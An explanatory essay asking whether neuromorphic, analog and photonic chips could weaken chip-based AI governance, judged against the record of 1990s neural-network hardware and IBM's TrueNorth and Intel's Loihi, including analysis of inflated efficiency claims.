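# What the failures of early neuromorphic chips say about claims that new chips will escape compute governance

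## What chip-based AI governance relies on, and how a new kind of chip could weaken it

Compute governance means influencing AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres that provide its computing power, or "compute". The most capable AI systems require enormous amounts of computation on specialised hardware, and a government can stop chips at a border far more easily than ideas or files. So the United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

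Both policies assume that advanced AI will keep running on roughly the hardware it uses now: digital processors, mostly designed by the US company Nvidia, that very few factories can make. Since the late 1980s, engineers have also built chips that work on other principles. Some imitate nerve cells, some compute with voltages or with light, and their makers have often claimed advantages of a hundredfold or more over the ordinary hardware of the day. Most of the early promises went largely unfulfilled. Some people still expect a new generation of these chips to become so efficient, or so easy to make, that controlling Nvidia-type hardware no longer gives much control over AI. How much the earlier failures count against that expectation depends partly on what chip governance relies on.

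### Why chips, when data and code are harder to hold

Later writers mostly start from the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds that compute alone scores high on four properties.

Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of chips. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone can download and use a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese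 manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends in turn on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips, so a rule can cover those chips without covering phones and laptops.

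According to the same account, this lets governments know who could train a leading model, for instance through reports from cloud companies (visibility); steer who gets to build what, by subsidy or by refusing a sale (allocation); and cut off a developer who breaks the rules (enforcement).

### The levers in late 2026

Chip-based AI governance relies mainly on export controls on chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates them the most fully implemented form of hardware enforcement. The US government introduced them in October 2022, tightened them a year later, and uses performance thresholds to decide which chips to restrict. Controls on manufacturing equipment also keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. In December 2024, the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies data fast enough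 to keep it working.

Training-compute thresholds apply to developers instead of shipments. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Developers report their own training compute, and Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical means of checking it.

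Other proposals would put the control inside the chip. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Cloud billing records and physical inspections are usable today, while a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations and a switch that disables the chip when its licence lapses still need research. According to one estimate in the paper, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. These on-chip mechanisms exist only if the maker builds them in, and a company or country outside the scheme would not build them into a challenger, meaning a chip of a different design whose makers claim a large advantage over mainstream hardware.

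### Four kinds of unconventional chip

Most of the work in running a neural network consists of repeating one small step, the multiply-accumulate. The chip multiplies an input by a weight, one of the numbers that store what the network has learned, and adds the product to a running total. For output $j$, with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, the total is $y_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i$. In a mainstream accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, fetching the weights from memory often uses more energy than multiplying them. Unconventional chips try to reduce the energy used for multiplication, fetching, or both.

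A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses. Typically, an artificial neuron stays idle until it has received enough input, then sends a brief pulse, called a spike, to the neurons it connects to. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) stress that such a chip's energy use depends on the number of meaningful events rather than clock ticks. This saves the most energy when little is happening, as when a camera watches an empty room. They also stress that many of these chips keep changing their own weights while in use. The term "neuromorphic" is loose, and they also apply it to IBM's NorthPole, which has run an ordinary language model using four-bit whole numbers.

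Analog computing represents numbers as continuous physical quantities instead of binary digits. A voltage $V_i$ across a component of conductance $G_{ij}$ produces a current equal to the product of the two. When many such components share one wire, their currents add, so the wire carries $I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$. This is the weighted sum used in neural networks, computed in a single step. The result is imprecise because components vary from one to the next, drift with temperature and pick up noise. The rest of the computer is digital, so converters have to translate every number on the way in and again on the way out.

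In-memory computing does arithmetic where the numbers are stored, to save the energy of moving them. The analog arrays just described, which store each weight as a conductance, are one way to do this, but digital versions also exist. If the weights have to stay in place, a model too large for one chip has to be spread across several. IBM ran a model with three billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards, each of which holds 192 megabytes.

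A photonic processor does part of its arithmetic with light. The brightness or phase of a beam represents a number, an optical element multiplies that number by dimming or shifting the beam, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Light travels along a chip with little loss, and beams of different colours can share one path. But optical elements are much larger than transistors (micrometres rather than nanometres). Light is also hard to store, so the weights usually sit in electronic memory, and signals have to be converted between electronic and optical form.

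### What "1,000 times more efficient" can mean

A chipmaker can truthfully claim a 1,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency when the customer sees only a twofold one, because the two can be measuring different things. The larger figure may cover only the energy of one multiply-accumulate operation inside the array. Measuring the whole chip adds the energy used by its converters, control circuits and on-board memory. Measuring a finished task, such as an answer or a trained model of equal quality, also adds the energy used by external memory, by networking, and by the chip while it waits.

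The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose multiplication accounts for a share $f$ of the energy a task takes, and a new chip cuts the energy per multiplication by a factor $k$. The task as a whole improves by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

With $k = 1{,}000$ and $f = 0.5$, the gain is 2.0. Even if multiplication had taken 90% of the energy, the gain would be just under 10.

Comparisons of whole tasks also need care. Kashif and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which NorthPole and an H100 GPU each ran a language model. NorthPole produced 42.19 tokens (fragments of words) per second per watt, about 73 times the H100's 0.58. But the NorthPole machine was serving 28 requests at once, while the H100 was serving one, which gives the fastest reply but leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. NorthPole also used four-bit numbers throughout, while the GPU kept its intermediate values at 16 bits. Neither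 machine was training a model. In their second example, Intel's Loihi 2 classifies a handwritten digit using about 0.0025 millijoules, while a GPU uses 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. Classifying a digit is a whole task, but a tiny one for a GPU built to run large models.

What matters most for governance is the system-level gain, which is the improvement that remains when every part of the task is counted. This gain determines how many chips and how much power a project needs.

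### Four ways a new chip could weaken the controls

A new chip would weaken chip-based governance most directly if nobody needed controlled equipment to make it. Analog and photonic designs don't depend on the smallest possible transistors for their advantage, so a useful one might be made with older manufacturing technology that doesn't need the most advanced, export-controlled machines. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neuromorphic chips "likely still require the silicon supply chain in the short term", but a silicon chip made in an older factory would still avoid the tightest controls, which apply to the advanced end of that supply chain.

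A chip can also fall outside the definitions that the rules use. Kashif and colleagues argue that export controls based on compute thresholds "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips", since spikes are not floating-point operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover any cluster with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s. It measures computing power mainly by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the bit length of the operation, and someone would have to decide how many H100s a chip that computes with light is equivalent to.

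Still, this looks like the easiest of the weaknesses to fix, because a regulator can rewrite a definition much faster than a country can build a chip industry. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say the October 2023 revision of US export rules "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", after which smuggling replaced legal workarounds, though those were ordinary chips. The NorthPole test also weakens the strong version of the worry, because it used a standard model, and anyone can count the multiply-accumulates that model requires, whichever chip performs them.

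Greater efficiency could hide a project by cutting its power use. If a system-level gain of 100 applied to the 20,000-chip cluster above, the same work would need about 255 kilowatts instead of 25 megawatts, too little to detect by satellite. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that states can probably see a good deal of one another's AI projects while frontier training "requires many thousands of advanced chips", but that this could change. However, a project that uses little power may still need many chips. One H100 ran the model that occupied 16 NorthPole cards. If the number of cards grew in proportion to the model, one with 300 billion weights would take 1,600 of them. An inspector checking electricity use might miss such an installation but could still trace the sale of that many cards.

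Finally, many suppliers might be able to make the chip. Export licences, chip registries and built-in meters all rely on there being only a few companies to deal with. Control is still possible with many suppliers. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, and states still control those goods, though imperfectly. But governments would lose the leverage that comes from a single indispensable firm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects America's rivals to build an alternative computing ecosystem eventually, and concludes that compute governance "as a foreign policy tool is no longer viable" once they have. Ball means a Chinese industry for leading-edge chips in general. An exotic design that older factories could produce would have the same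 effect more directly.

A new chip can sell well without weakening chip-based governance. A photonic processor that TSMC makes on its most advanced process for a Californian company could take half of Nvidia's market and still be subject to every control described here, perhaps after the rules were reworded. Conversely, a chip that is expensive, hard to program and uncompetitive in an open market might still be useful to a state that cannot buy Nvidia's. Commercial failure is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a chip could escape governance. To escape, a chip would have to perform at the scale advanced AI requires and also avoid the controls on mainstream chips.

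### Who expects a break and who doubts it

Kashif and colleagues argue most explicitly that the current rules do not fit. They want regulators to sort systems by architecture, require makers to publish the energy used per output, and track how fast a chip changes its own weights. But they are mostly concerned with auditing devices that learn as they run, such as health monitors and vehicles. They describe the neuromorphic supply chain as "still juvenile", and they treat the revoked 2023 US order as if it were in force. Their evidence supports new audit rules for small adaptive devices better than it supports the idea that a frontier AI project could evade export controls.

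Other papers do not examine the question in depth. Ansari writes that hardware for neuromorphic, quantum and optical computing is "not systematically addressed" in the taxonomy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the US criteria for what counts as an AI chip and leaves a full analysis of which chips should count to later work. It cautions that frontier AI's dependence on specialised hardware "may not remain the case in the future", but its worked example of a problem is a pool of gaming GPUs, which are conventional chips.

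Sastry and colleagues conclude that hardware and software progress "will over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms", but in a footnote they doubt that dramatically better hardware would do away with the approach. They call neuromorphic chips "primarily useful for inference" (running a finished model rather than training one) and optical computing "mostly speculative". The point about inference is less reassuring now, because developers also raise a model's capability by using more compute while it answers. Ansari lists this among the things that training thresholds fail to capture.

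The two statements are compatible because one concerns absolute capability and the other relative capability. Better chips let more people reach any fixed level of performance, so controls aimed at that level become less effective over time. But as long as more compute produces a better model, whoever owns the most of the better chips will be ahead, and regulators can watch those owners instead. This works if only one or two firms can make the new chip, but if dozens of older factories could make it, regulators would have no short list of makers through which to find the owners.

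## The neural-network computers of 1988 to 1996

Between about 1988 and 1996, companies and universities in the United States, Europe and Japan built many special computers for neural networks, but the business never grew large. Some people have blamed this on ordinary processors improving too fast, which may also be a problem for new chips today. Others have argued that the neural networks of the time were too small to need special hardware, which would make the episode much weaker evidence about chips for today's models.

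### What DARPA's panels expected

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s. Atlas and Suzuki (1989), in *Digital Systems for Artificial Neural Networks*, credit cheap computing power and two influential papers, one of which introduced back-propagation, a way to train a layered network by passing its errors backwards to adjust each weight. In the summer of 1987 almost 2,000 people attended a neural-network meeting in San Diego. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid for a national review, published as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). The review's panels heard some 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988.

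Jasper Lupo, who sponsored the study at DARPA, said he personally believed neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. Bernard Widrow, the Stanford engineer who directed it, worried about hype, which he thought made the work controversial among scientists. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job.

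The panels measured hardware speed in interconnects per second. An interconnect is a weighted link between two artificial neurons, and using it once takes one multiply-accumulate. A Sun-3, an engineering workstation of the time, processed 250,000 interconnects a second, and a Cray X-MP supercomputer processed 50 million. The panels estimated that a fly's nervous system processes a billion.

Researchers expected new hardware to reach about a trillion interconnects per second within five or six years. Small networks could run on conventional digital chips, but they thought the field would have to rely on new technologies in the longer term. Analog chips seemed closest to practical use, because a resistor can hold a weight without separate memory, and optical systems seemed furthest from it. Without better hardware, MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned, the field would "once again drift off into the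 wilderness".

The panels' own survey of applications does not fit that warning well. Researchers described 77 applications to the panels, and only four were in use: a loan-risk system, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words, and a one-neuron device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. None of the four used special neural-network hardware. Researchers' existing machines also had enough speed and memory for the current applications. The panels concluded that a lack of money and hardware was holding applications back, but the same facts could also mean that few people had a problem that needed the hardware.

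### A crowded field of designs

Reetuparna Das, a computer architect at the University of Michigan, lists 17 neural-network machines or chip families on the blog Computer Architecture Today, in addition to those in a table from 1988. The list includes Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and Hughes, as well as small specialist firms.

The simplest products were boards that plugged into an ordinary computer. SAIC, a US contractor, claimed 10 million connections per second (another name for interconnects) for its Delta board when running a network, and 2 million when training one. Atlas and Suzuki point out that the board used a single fast processor with fast memory, and no parallel processing. At the other extreme, the Swiss machine MANTRA I had a grid of up to 1,600 very simple processors. A company called BPD built an optical computer in which arrays of light-emitting diodes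 sent signals to arrays of light sensors.

Intel sold an analog chip called ETANN. Each of its 10,240 artificial synapses stored a weight as electric charge on an insulated electrode, the way flash memory stores data. *Neurocomputing hardware* (Hammerstrom and Rehfuss, 1993) includes it as one of three examples of commercial neural-network chips. The company Mythic later took up the idea of computing with analog flash cells.

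### CNAPS: 64 processors and one stream of instructions

The US company Adaptive Solutions chose a digital design, which it called CNAPS. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991), in *CNAPS (Connected Network of Adaptive ProcessorS)*, gave the company's reasons: digital chips were easier to manufacture than analog ones, more precise, and easier to fit into existing systems.

Each chip had 64 simple processors in a row. A separate controller sent all of them the same instruction on every clock tick, an arrangement called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). Each processor had a multiplier, an adder and four kilobytes of private memory for weights. To compute a layer of a network, the programmer assigned one neuron to each processor. The chip then broadcast the inputs one per tick, and every processor multiplied the current input by its own weight and added the product to a running total. With $N$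 processors and $N$ inputs, this covers $N^2$ connections in $N$ ticks.

The claimed speed of 1.6 billion multiply-accumulates per second follows from the design, in which 64 processors each did one per tick at 25 million ticks per second. The chip used about 4 watts. To keep costs down, Adaptive Solutions put 80 processors on each chip and switched out faulty ones, so that a chip with a few defects still worked.

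The chip reached 1.6 billion connections per second only when all 64 processors had work to do. Hammerstrom and Tahara also reported its speed on a real job, training NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. The network had 203 inputs, 64 neurons in the middle layer and 26 outputs. One chip trained it in six seconds, updating 183 million connections per second, about a ninth of the headline figure. Much of the difference is expected, because training a connection takes more arithmetic than using it. But each processor also handled only one neuron, so 38 of the 64 were idle while the chip computed the output layer.

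Four CNAPS chips were credited with 1,067 million updates per second, compared with 7 million for a Cray 2 supercomputer. That is about 150 times as many, but the Cray was a poor choice for the job. The DARPA panels had already found that supercomputers offered little more for neural networks than much cheaper systems. The comparison did not include an ordinary workstation, which many researchers would have used instead.

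CNAPS did find some users. Hammerstrom and Tahara described a Mitsubishi application that read printed Japanese characters at 400 per second. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) reports that physicists studying collisions between electrons and protons in the H1 experiment used CNAPS boards to help select data as the experiment ran. Particle physics suited this hardware unusually well because a late answer was useless there. *Survey of neural network hardware* (Lindsey and Lindblad, 1995) also took its examples of working systems from that field.

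### SYNAPSE-1 and its 8,000-fold claim

Siemens and the University of Mannheim built a larger machine, SYNAPSE-1, and had a prototype running in autumn 1992. It had eight chips, arranged in two rows of four, with 16 multipliers each. The chips formed a systolic array, in which numbers move from one chip to the next in step and each chip adds its share to the sums passing through. The machine stored its weights in ordinary memory chips on a separate board, so it could hold far larger networks than a CNAPS chip, which had to fit every weight into its own small memories. Standard Motorola processors handled the remaining steps.

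At 40 million ticks per second, the eight chips could process about 5 billion connections per second, 1/200 of the trillion that DARPA's panels had expected by 1993 or 1994. The memory could deliver only 1.28 gigabytes per second, or 640 million 16-bit weights, so the machine reached its peak speed only when it applied each weight it fetched to about eight different inputs. A user who processed one input at a time would have got roughly an eighth of the peak.

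The designers claimed that the prototype ran a test algorithm 8,000 times as fast as a Sun SPARC-2 workstation. This figure is somewhat suspect. Even if the prototype ran at its full 5 billion connections per second, the workstation can have managed only about 640,000, just two and a half times the speed that MIT Lincoln Laboratory listed for the older Sun-3. At 40 million clock cycles per second, the SPARC-2 would have spent more than 60 cycles on each connection. Perhaps the workstation's program was slow, or the test relied on a kind of arithmetic that the workstation did badly.

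The table gives the speeds of some of these machines in connections per second. Apart from those for the Sun-3 and the Cray 2, most of the figures originally came from the manufacturers.

| Machine | Running a network | Training a network | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-3 workstation | 250,000 | – | MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| HNC ANZA board | 45,000 | – | MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| HNC ANZA Plus board | 6 million | 1.8 million | Atlas and Suzuki |
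| SAIC Delta board | 10 million | 2 million | Atlas and Suzuki |
| Cray 2 supercomputer | – | 7 million | Hammerstrom and Tahara |
| CNAPS, one chip | 1.6 billion | 183 million (NETtalk) | Hammerstrom and Tahara |
| SYNAPSE-1 prototype | 5 billion | – | Siemens and Mannheim |

The first ANZA board, from the specialist firm HNC, was slower than a Sun-3. It still made sense as an upgrade for someone with a PC, which ran at only 25,000, but not for someone who already had a good workstation.

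### What happened on real problems

Misra and Saha describe a more direct test, in which Ienne and colleagues ran a small problem on two of the commercial machines while surveying digital neural-network hardware. Most of the training runs were slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster.

An earlier experiment suggests why problem size matters. Atlas and Suzuki report that a researcher named Beynon trained networks on 40 transputers, processors designed to work in groups, and compared them with a single Sun-3. The transputers were always faster, but at best only about 13 times faster. Their advantage was greatest on the largest network, which had 51,200 weights. On smaller networks, they spent a larger share of their time exchanging messages.

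Connections per second can also be a misleading measure of speed when the special hardware uses less precise numbers, because the network may then need more training steps to reach the same result, or may never reach it. Misra and Saha report that Cornu and Ienne proposed correcting for this by multiplying the raw speed-up by an "algorithmic efficiency". If a machine performs each step 20 times as fast but needs five times as many steps, the efficiency is 0.2 and the real speed-up is 4. Lower precision did not always have this effect. Adaptive Solutions saw no appreciable difference on NETtalk between 16-bit whole numbers and 32-bit floating-point numbers.

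Surveys of the time nevertheless compared machines largely on such figures. Das reproduces a throughput comparison from Heemskerk's 1995 survey. Atlas and Suzuki warned readers that their own table left out cost, flexibility and number size, and that the fastest designs might be hard to adapt to new algorithms. Their table's top entry, 690 billion connections per second, was a projection for a machine they had designed themselves. The fastest entry that was not a projection reached 17 million connections per second.

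By 2000, the computer architect Amos Omondi was asking in a paper's title whether neurocomputers were "a dead end". Some of the hardware did better than that, and ten years later Misra and Saha could still list working products, including speech-recognition chips and traffic-monitoring systems, although they too describe commercial adoption as slow.

### How a lead shrinks

Two short calculations help to explain how a machine with a very large claimed lead could end up with so little advantage.

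The first is about delay. Suppose that a challenger is $L$ times as fast as mainstream hardware when its makers measure it. Mainstream hardware then doubles in speed every $d$ years, while the challenger stays the same. After $t$ years the mainstream hardware is $2^{t/d}$ times as fast as it was, so the remaining lead is

$$\frac{L}{2^{t/d}}.$$

If a chip starts with an $L$-fold performance lead over ordinary processors, and their performance doubles every $d$ years, the lead disappears after $t = d \log_2 L$ years. For processors of the period, $d$ was roughly 1.5, so a tenfold lead would last about five years. If the company needs three of those years to turn its prototype into a product with working software, its lead is only 2.5-fold when sales begin.

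The formula assumes that the challenger's chip does not improve, which is not always true. A company with good sales can move its design to each new manufacturing process and keep its lead, but one with few sales will struggle to pay for that. The formula therefore describes unsuccessful challengers better than successful ones.

It also doesn't explain what happened to the machines with the largest claimed leads. With $d = 1.5$, an 8,000-fold lead takes more than 19 years to disappear, so SYNAPSE-1 should have stayed ahead of ordinary workstations until about 2011. If its lead was much smaller in practice, something other than the progress of workstations must have reduced it.

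The likely culprit is the work that the special hardware did not speed up. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is the earlier energy formula applied to time. If the new hardware speeds up a share $f$ of the original running time by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $s = 100$, the gain is about 9. Increasing $s$ from 100 to 8,000 raises it only to just under 10, because the other tenth of the work takes as long as before. In a neural-network application, that tenth might include preparing the images, moving data to and from the board, and using the output.

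Bell Laboratories had this kind of trouble with a board it built around ANNA, its partly analog chip. The board processed between 30 and 400 million connections per second, depending on the application. The chip could have gone faster, but the rest of the board could not supply data quickly enough. The engineers expected a dedicated controller to make the board up to ten times as fast.

Together, the two effects can quickly erase a large lead. A chip that is 100 times as fast on 90% of the work makes the whole job about nine times as fast, and faster workstations match that in less than five years. A good plug-in board could stay useful for longer than a complete machine, because its owner could move it to a newer computer, which would do the remaining tenth of the work faster. After five years, the board would still be ten times as fast as the new computer at its own part of the job, and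 the whole job would run about five times as fast with the board as without it. The board would still have to fit the new computer, and somebody would have to keep its software up to date.

### Why the machines failed, and which reasons still apply

The most familiar explanation for the failure of these machines is that ordinary processors improved quickly. Lindsey, in *Neural Networks in Hardware*, recalls that many early researchers thought neural networks would need special hardware, probably analog. Conventional computers then became powerful enough for software to succeed in a number of applications, while special hardware developed slowly. This is surely part of the explanation, but it does not account for the finding by Ienne and colleagues that special machines were already slower than a workstation, or barely faster, while they were still on the market.

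Small networks and small datasets explain that result better. The DARPA panels highlighted a network that told undersea rocks from metal cylinders by their sonar echoes. The version they illustrated had 60 inputs, 12 middle neurons and two outputs, with 744 weights between them. Its training took about 30,000 trials on 104 examples, or some 22 million uses of a weight. A Sun-3 could do that in about a minute and a half, or perhaps five minutes with the extra arithmetic that training requires, so few people would buy a special computer to do it faster. Networks this small also made the special machines look worse than they were, because many processors sat idle and overheads took up a larger share of the time.

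This explanation is much weaker today. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is roughly a million billion times the arithmetic in the six-second NETtalk run. Modern developers can keep a very large number of multipliers busy, and multiplication makes up a far larger share of their work than it did for a loan-risk system on a PC. So $f$ in Amdahl's law is often closer to 1 now, although a new chip still has to receive its data from outside.

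The small market of the 1990s was partly a result of the small networks, but it also raised the cost of each chip. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth explain the economics in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). A chipmaker has to pay for a design before it can sell any chips. If the design costs $20 million, that adds $20,000 to the cost of each chip when the company sells 1,000 of them, but only $20 when it sells a million. A specialised chip makes economic sense when it is much faster than a general-purpose one, enough people buy it, and general-purpose chips improve so slowly that customers gain little by waiting. The neural-network computers of the 1990s mostly fell short on all three counts.

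Conditions are better for specialised chips today. AI developers buy hardware in large quantities, and Thompson and Spanuth argue that slower progress in general-purpose processors makes specialisation worthwhile for more users. But a new AI chip now competes mainly with mainstream accelerators rather than general-purpose processors. These accelerators are already specialised for the same arithmetic, sell in large numbers and are still improving quickly, so the race that Lindsey describes continues against stronger competition. That race matters less to a government that cannot buy Nvidia's chips, because it could pay the design costs itself and would compare the new chip with whatever else it could get.

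Poor software was a problem throughout the period. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that massively parallel computers were hard to program, which limited their use in neural-network research. SYNAPSE-1 came with a simulator that required no programming, but users who wanted the highest speed had to understand the machine's memory, its several processors and its operating system. Anguita and Valle (2001) report that hardware designers often simplified an algorithm to suit their chip, or invented a new one, and that usually nobody had tested the result thoroughly on real applications. They also report that many algorithms with a sound theory behind them did not fit special hardware.

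This explanation probably applies best to new chips. Developers now have large amounts of code for mainstream accelerators, and they change their models often, so a chip that suits only this year's algorithms is a risky purchase. The burden is smaller for a single laboratory or state programme that runs one family of models at great scale, because it has to adapt its software to the new chip once, whereas a chip company has to satisfy many customers with different programs.

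The basic designs were probably not at fault. As Das notes in Computer Architecture Today, modern AI accelerators, like MANTRA I, use systolic arrays and adjustable numerical precision. Those ideas became valuable once networks were large enough to need them. But they returned in digital chips made in the most advanced factories, and export controls now cover those chips.

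## IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi

In the 2010s, IBM and Intel built brain-inspired chips with long-term funding and access to modern factories, both of which the small neural-network companies of the 1990s had lacked. DARPA, which had paid for the neural-network review of the late 1980s, funded IBM's TrueNorth through the SyNAPSE programme, which began in November 2008, according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015). Intel paid for its own chip, Loihi. Cutress (2021), in *An Interview with Intel Lab's Mike Davies*, reports that Intel made its successor, Loihi 2, on a pre-production version of the Intel 4 manufacturing process. If money and manufacturing had been the main obstacles in the 1990s, these chips should have done much better than their predecessors.

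### Why a spiking chip saves energy only when little happens

A spiking chip works in short time steps, and each neuron's running total of incoming spikes decides when it sends one itself. *TrueHappiness* (2016), a paper on recognising emotions with TrueNorth, describes the terms of this sum. In simplified form, the total $V_j$ of neuron $j$ changes as follows:

$$V_j(t) = V_j(t-1) + \sum_i A_i(t)\, w_{ij}\, s_{ij} - \lambda_j.$$

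Here $A_i(t)$ is 1 if input $i$ has just spiked and 0 otherwise, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the connection is switched on and 0 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ is the connection's strength, and $\lambda_j$ is a leak that removes the effect of old inputs over time. Since $A_i$ and $w_{ij}$ can only be 0 or 1, the chip never has to multiply. It adds $s_{ij}$ when a spike arrives through a connection that is switched on, and does no computation for connections that carry no spike.

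Whether this saves energy depends on how many spikes there are. A conventional chip performs one multiply-accumulate per connection for each input, at an energy cost of $e_m$. A spiking chip spreads the same input over $T$ time steps. If each connection carries a spike in a fraction $a$ of those steps, and each spike costs $e_s$, the spiking chip uses less energy only if

$$aT < \frac{e_m}{e_s}.$$

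*Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021), written entirely by Intel employees, says that a spike operation on Loihi takes more energy ($e_s$) than a multiply-accumulate on a typical custom accelerator. Adding is easier than multiplying, but support for sparse, irregular connections adds overhead. Loihi therefore saves energy only if the average connection carries less than one spike per input. That is difficult when the number of spikes represents a value, as it does when an ordinary network is converted in the usual way. Telling 16 levels apart by counting takes up to 15 spikes, and 256 levels take up to 255.

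The formula leaves out the energy that these chips save by computing where the weights are stored. A GPU uses energy $e_f$ to fetch each weight, but can then apply it to a batch of $B$ inputs, so the condition becomes $aTe_s < e_m + e_f/B$. Researchers have run most of the comparisons with a batch of one, where the GPU uses the full $e_f$ each time it applies a weight. That is a fair test for a robot that must react to each camera image as it arrives, but a data centre with thousands of users can fill large batches.

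### TrueNorth

IBM presented TrueNorth in the journal *Science* in 2014. The chip was made on a 28-nanometre process and had 5.4 billion transistors. Its 4,096 cores held just over a million neurons and 268 million synapses. According to *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016), the chip's designers claimed that it used less than 100 milliwatts.

*Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) credits TrueNorth with 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt and a power density about a thousandth of a typical CPU's. Power density measures watts per square centimetre, so a chip can score well by doing very little computation. At the quoted efficiency, a TrueNorth drawing its typical 65 milliwatts performs about 3 billion synaptic operations per second. The SYNAPSE-1 prototype of 1992, unrelated to DARPA's programme, could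 process 5 billion connections per second at its peak. TrueNorth was clearly a low-power chip rather than a fast one, though this comparison is a little unfair because TrueNorth skips connections without spikes, and *Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits* (2022) puts its upper limit at just under 60 billion synaptic operations per second.

IBM achieved the low power partly by restricting what the chip could do. Each time step lasted a millisecond, and each neuron had 256 possible inputs and could give them only four different strengths. The chip could not learn, so researchers had to train its networks on other machines. Ordinary deep networks have finely graded weights and often many more inputs per neuron, so researchers had to redesign them for TrueNorth. The emotion-recognition researchers, for example, got a wider choice of weights by feeding each input into several of a neuron's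 256 input lines, which left fewer lines for other inputs.

Redesigned networks ran efficiently as long as they fitted on one chip. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), a single TrueNorth chip classified 1,200 to 2,600 colour images per second and 6,100 to 7,350 per joule, although the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Boards with several chips classified only 360 to 1,420 images per joule.

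Davies and colleagues found few, if any, published results in which TrueNorth beat the best hardware of its time. They suspect its slow speed and restricted features were to blame. On one optimisation problem, TrueNorth used about as much power as Loihi but took at least a million times as long. Davies and colleagues had a rival chip to promote, but IBM's next design dropped most of these restrictions, which suggests IBM also saw them as a problem.

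### Where Loihi was better, and where it wasn't

Intel released Loihi to researchers in March 2018. It had about 131,000 neurons, far fewer than TrueNorth, but each was more flexible. Weights could have up to nine bits, signals could arrive after a chosen delay, and the chip could change its own weights while running.

Results for neuromorphic chips are hard to compare. Kashif and colleagues say that before the shared NeuroBench tests appeared in 2023, research groups reported in different units and chose tasks that favoured their own designs. Davies and colleagues tried to do better by collecting Loihi results that included measurements of accuracy, energy and time. Some figures use the energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes.

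| Task | Compared with | Result on Loihi |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compact description of an image | Intel Core i7 CPU | Up to 100,000 times faster, with up to a million times less energy |
| Finding the shortest route through a network | Intel Xeon CPU | Over 100 times faster, except on the smallest networks |
| Recognising digits with a recurrent network | GPU, one input at a time | Energy-delay product 60,000 times lower |
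| Recognising digits with a recurrent network | GPU, larger batches | Energy-delay product 37 times lower |
| Small feed-forward networks | Various chips | Up to 100 times less energy, at similar speed |
| Large feed-forward networks | Various chips | Much slower |

The largest gains came from a problem that suits spikes unusually well. Neurons represent different visual patterns that might make up an image, and each active neuron suppresses its rivals, so most of the network soon stops firing. A CPU cannot easily take advantage of this inactivity. The figures somewhat overstate Loihi's advantage, because its answers were only within about 1% of the best possible, while the CPU's method could reach much more accurate ones if it ran for longer. The route-finding times exclude preparation, which could take hours for a network with a million points.

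Batching alone reduced Loihi's advantage on the digit task from 60,000-fold to 37-fold. That is still large, but the network was small and recurrent, meaning its neurons feed signals back to one another.

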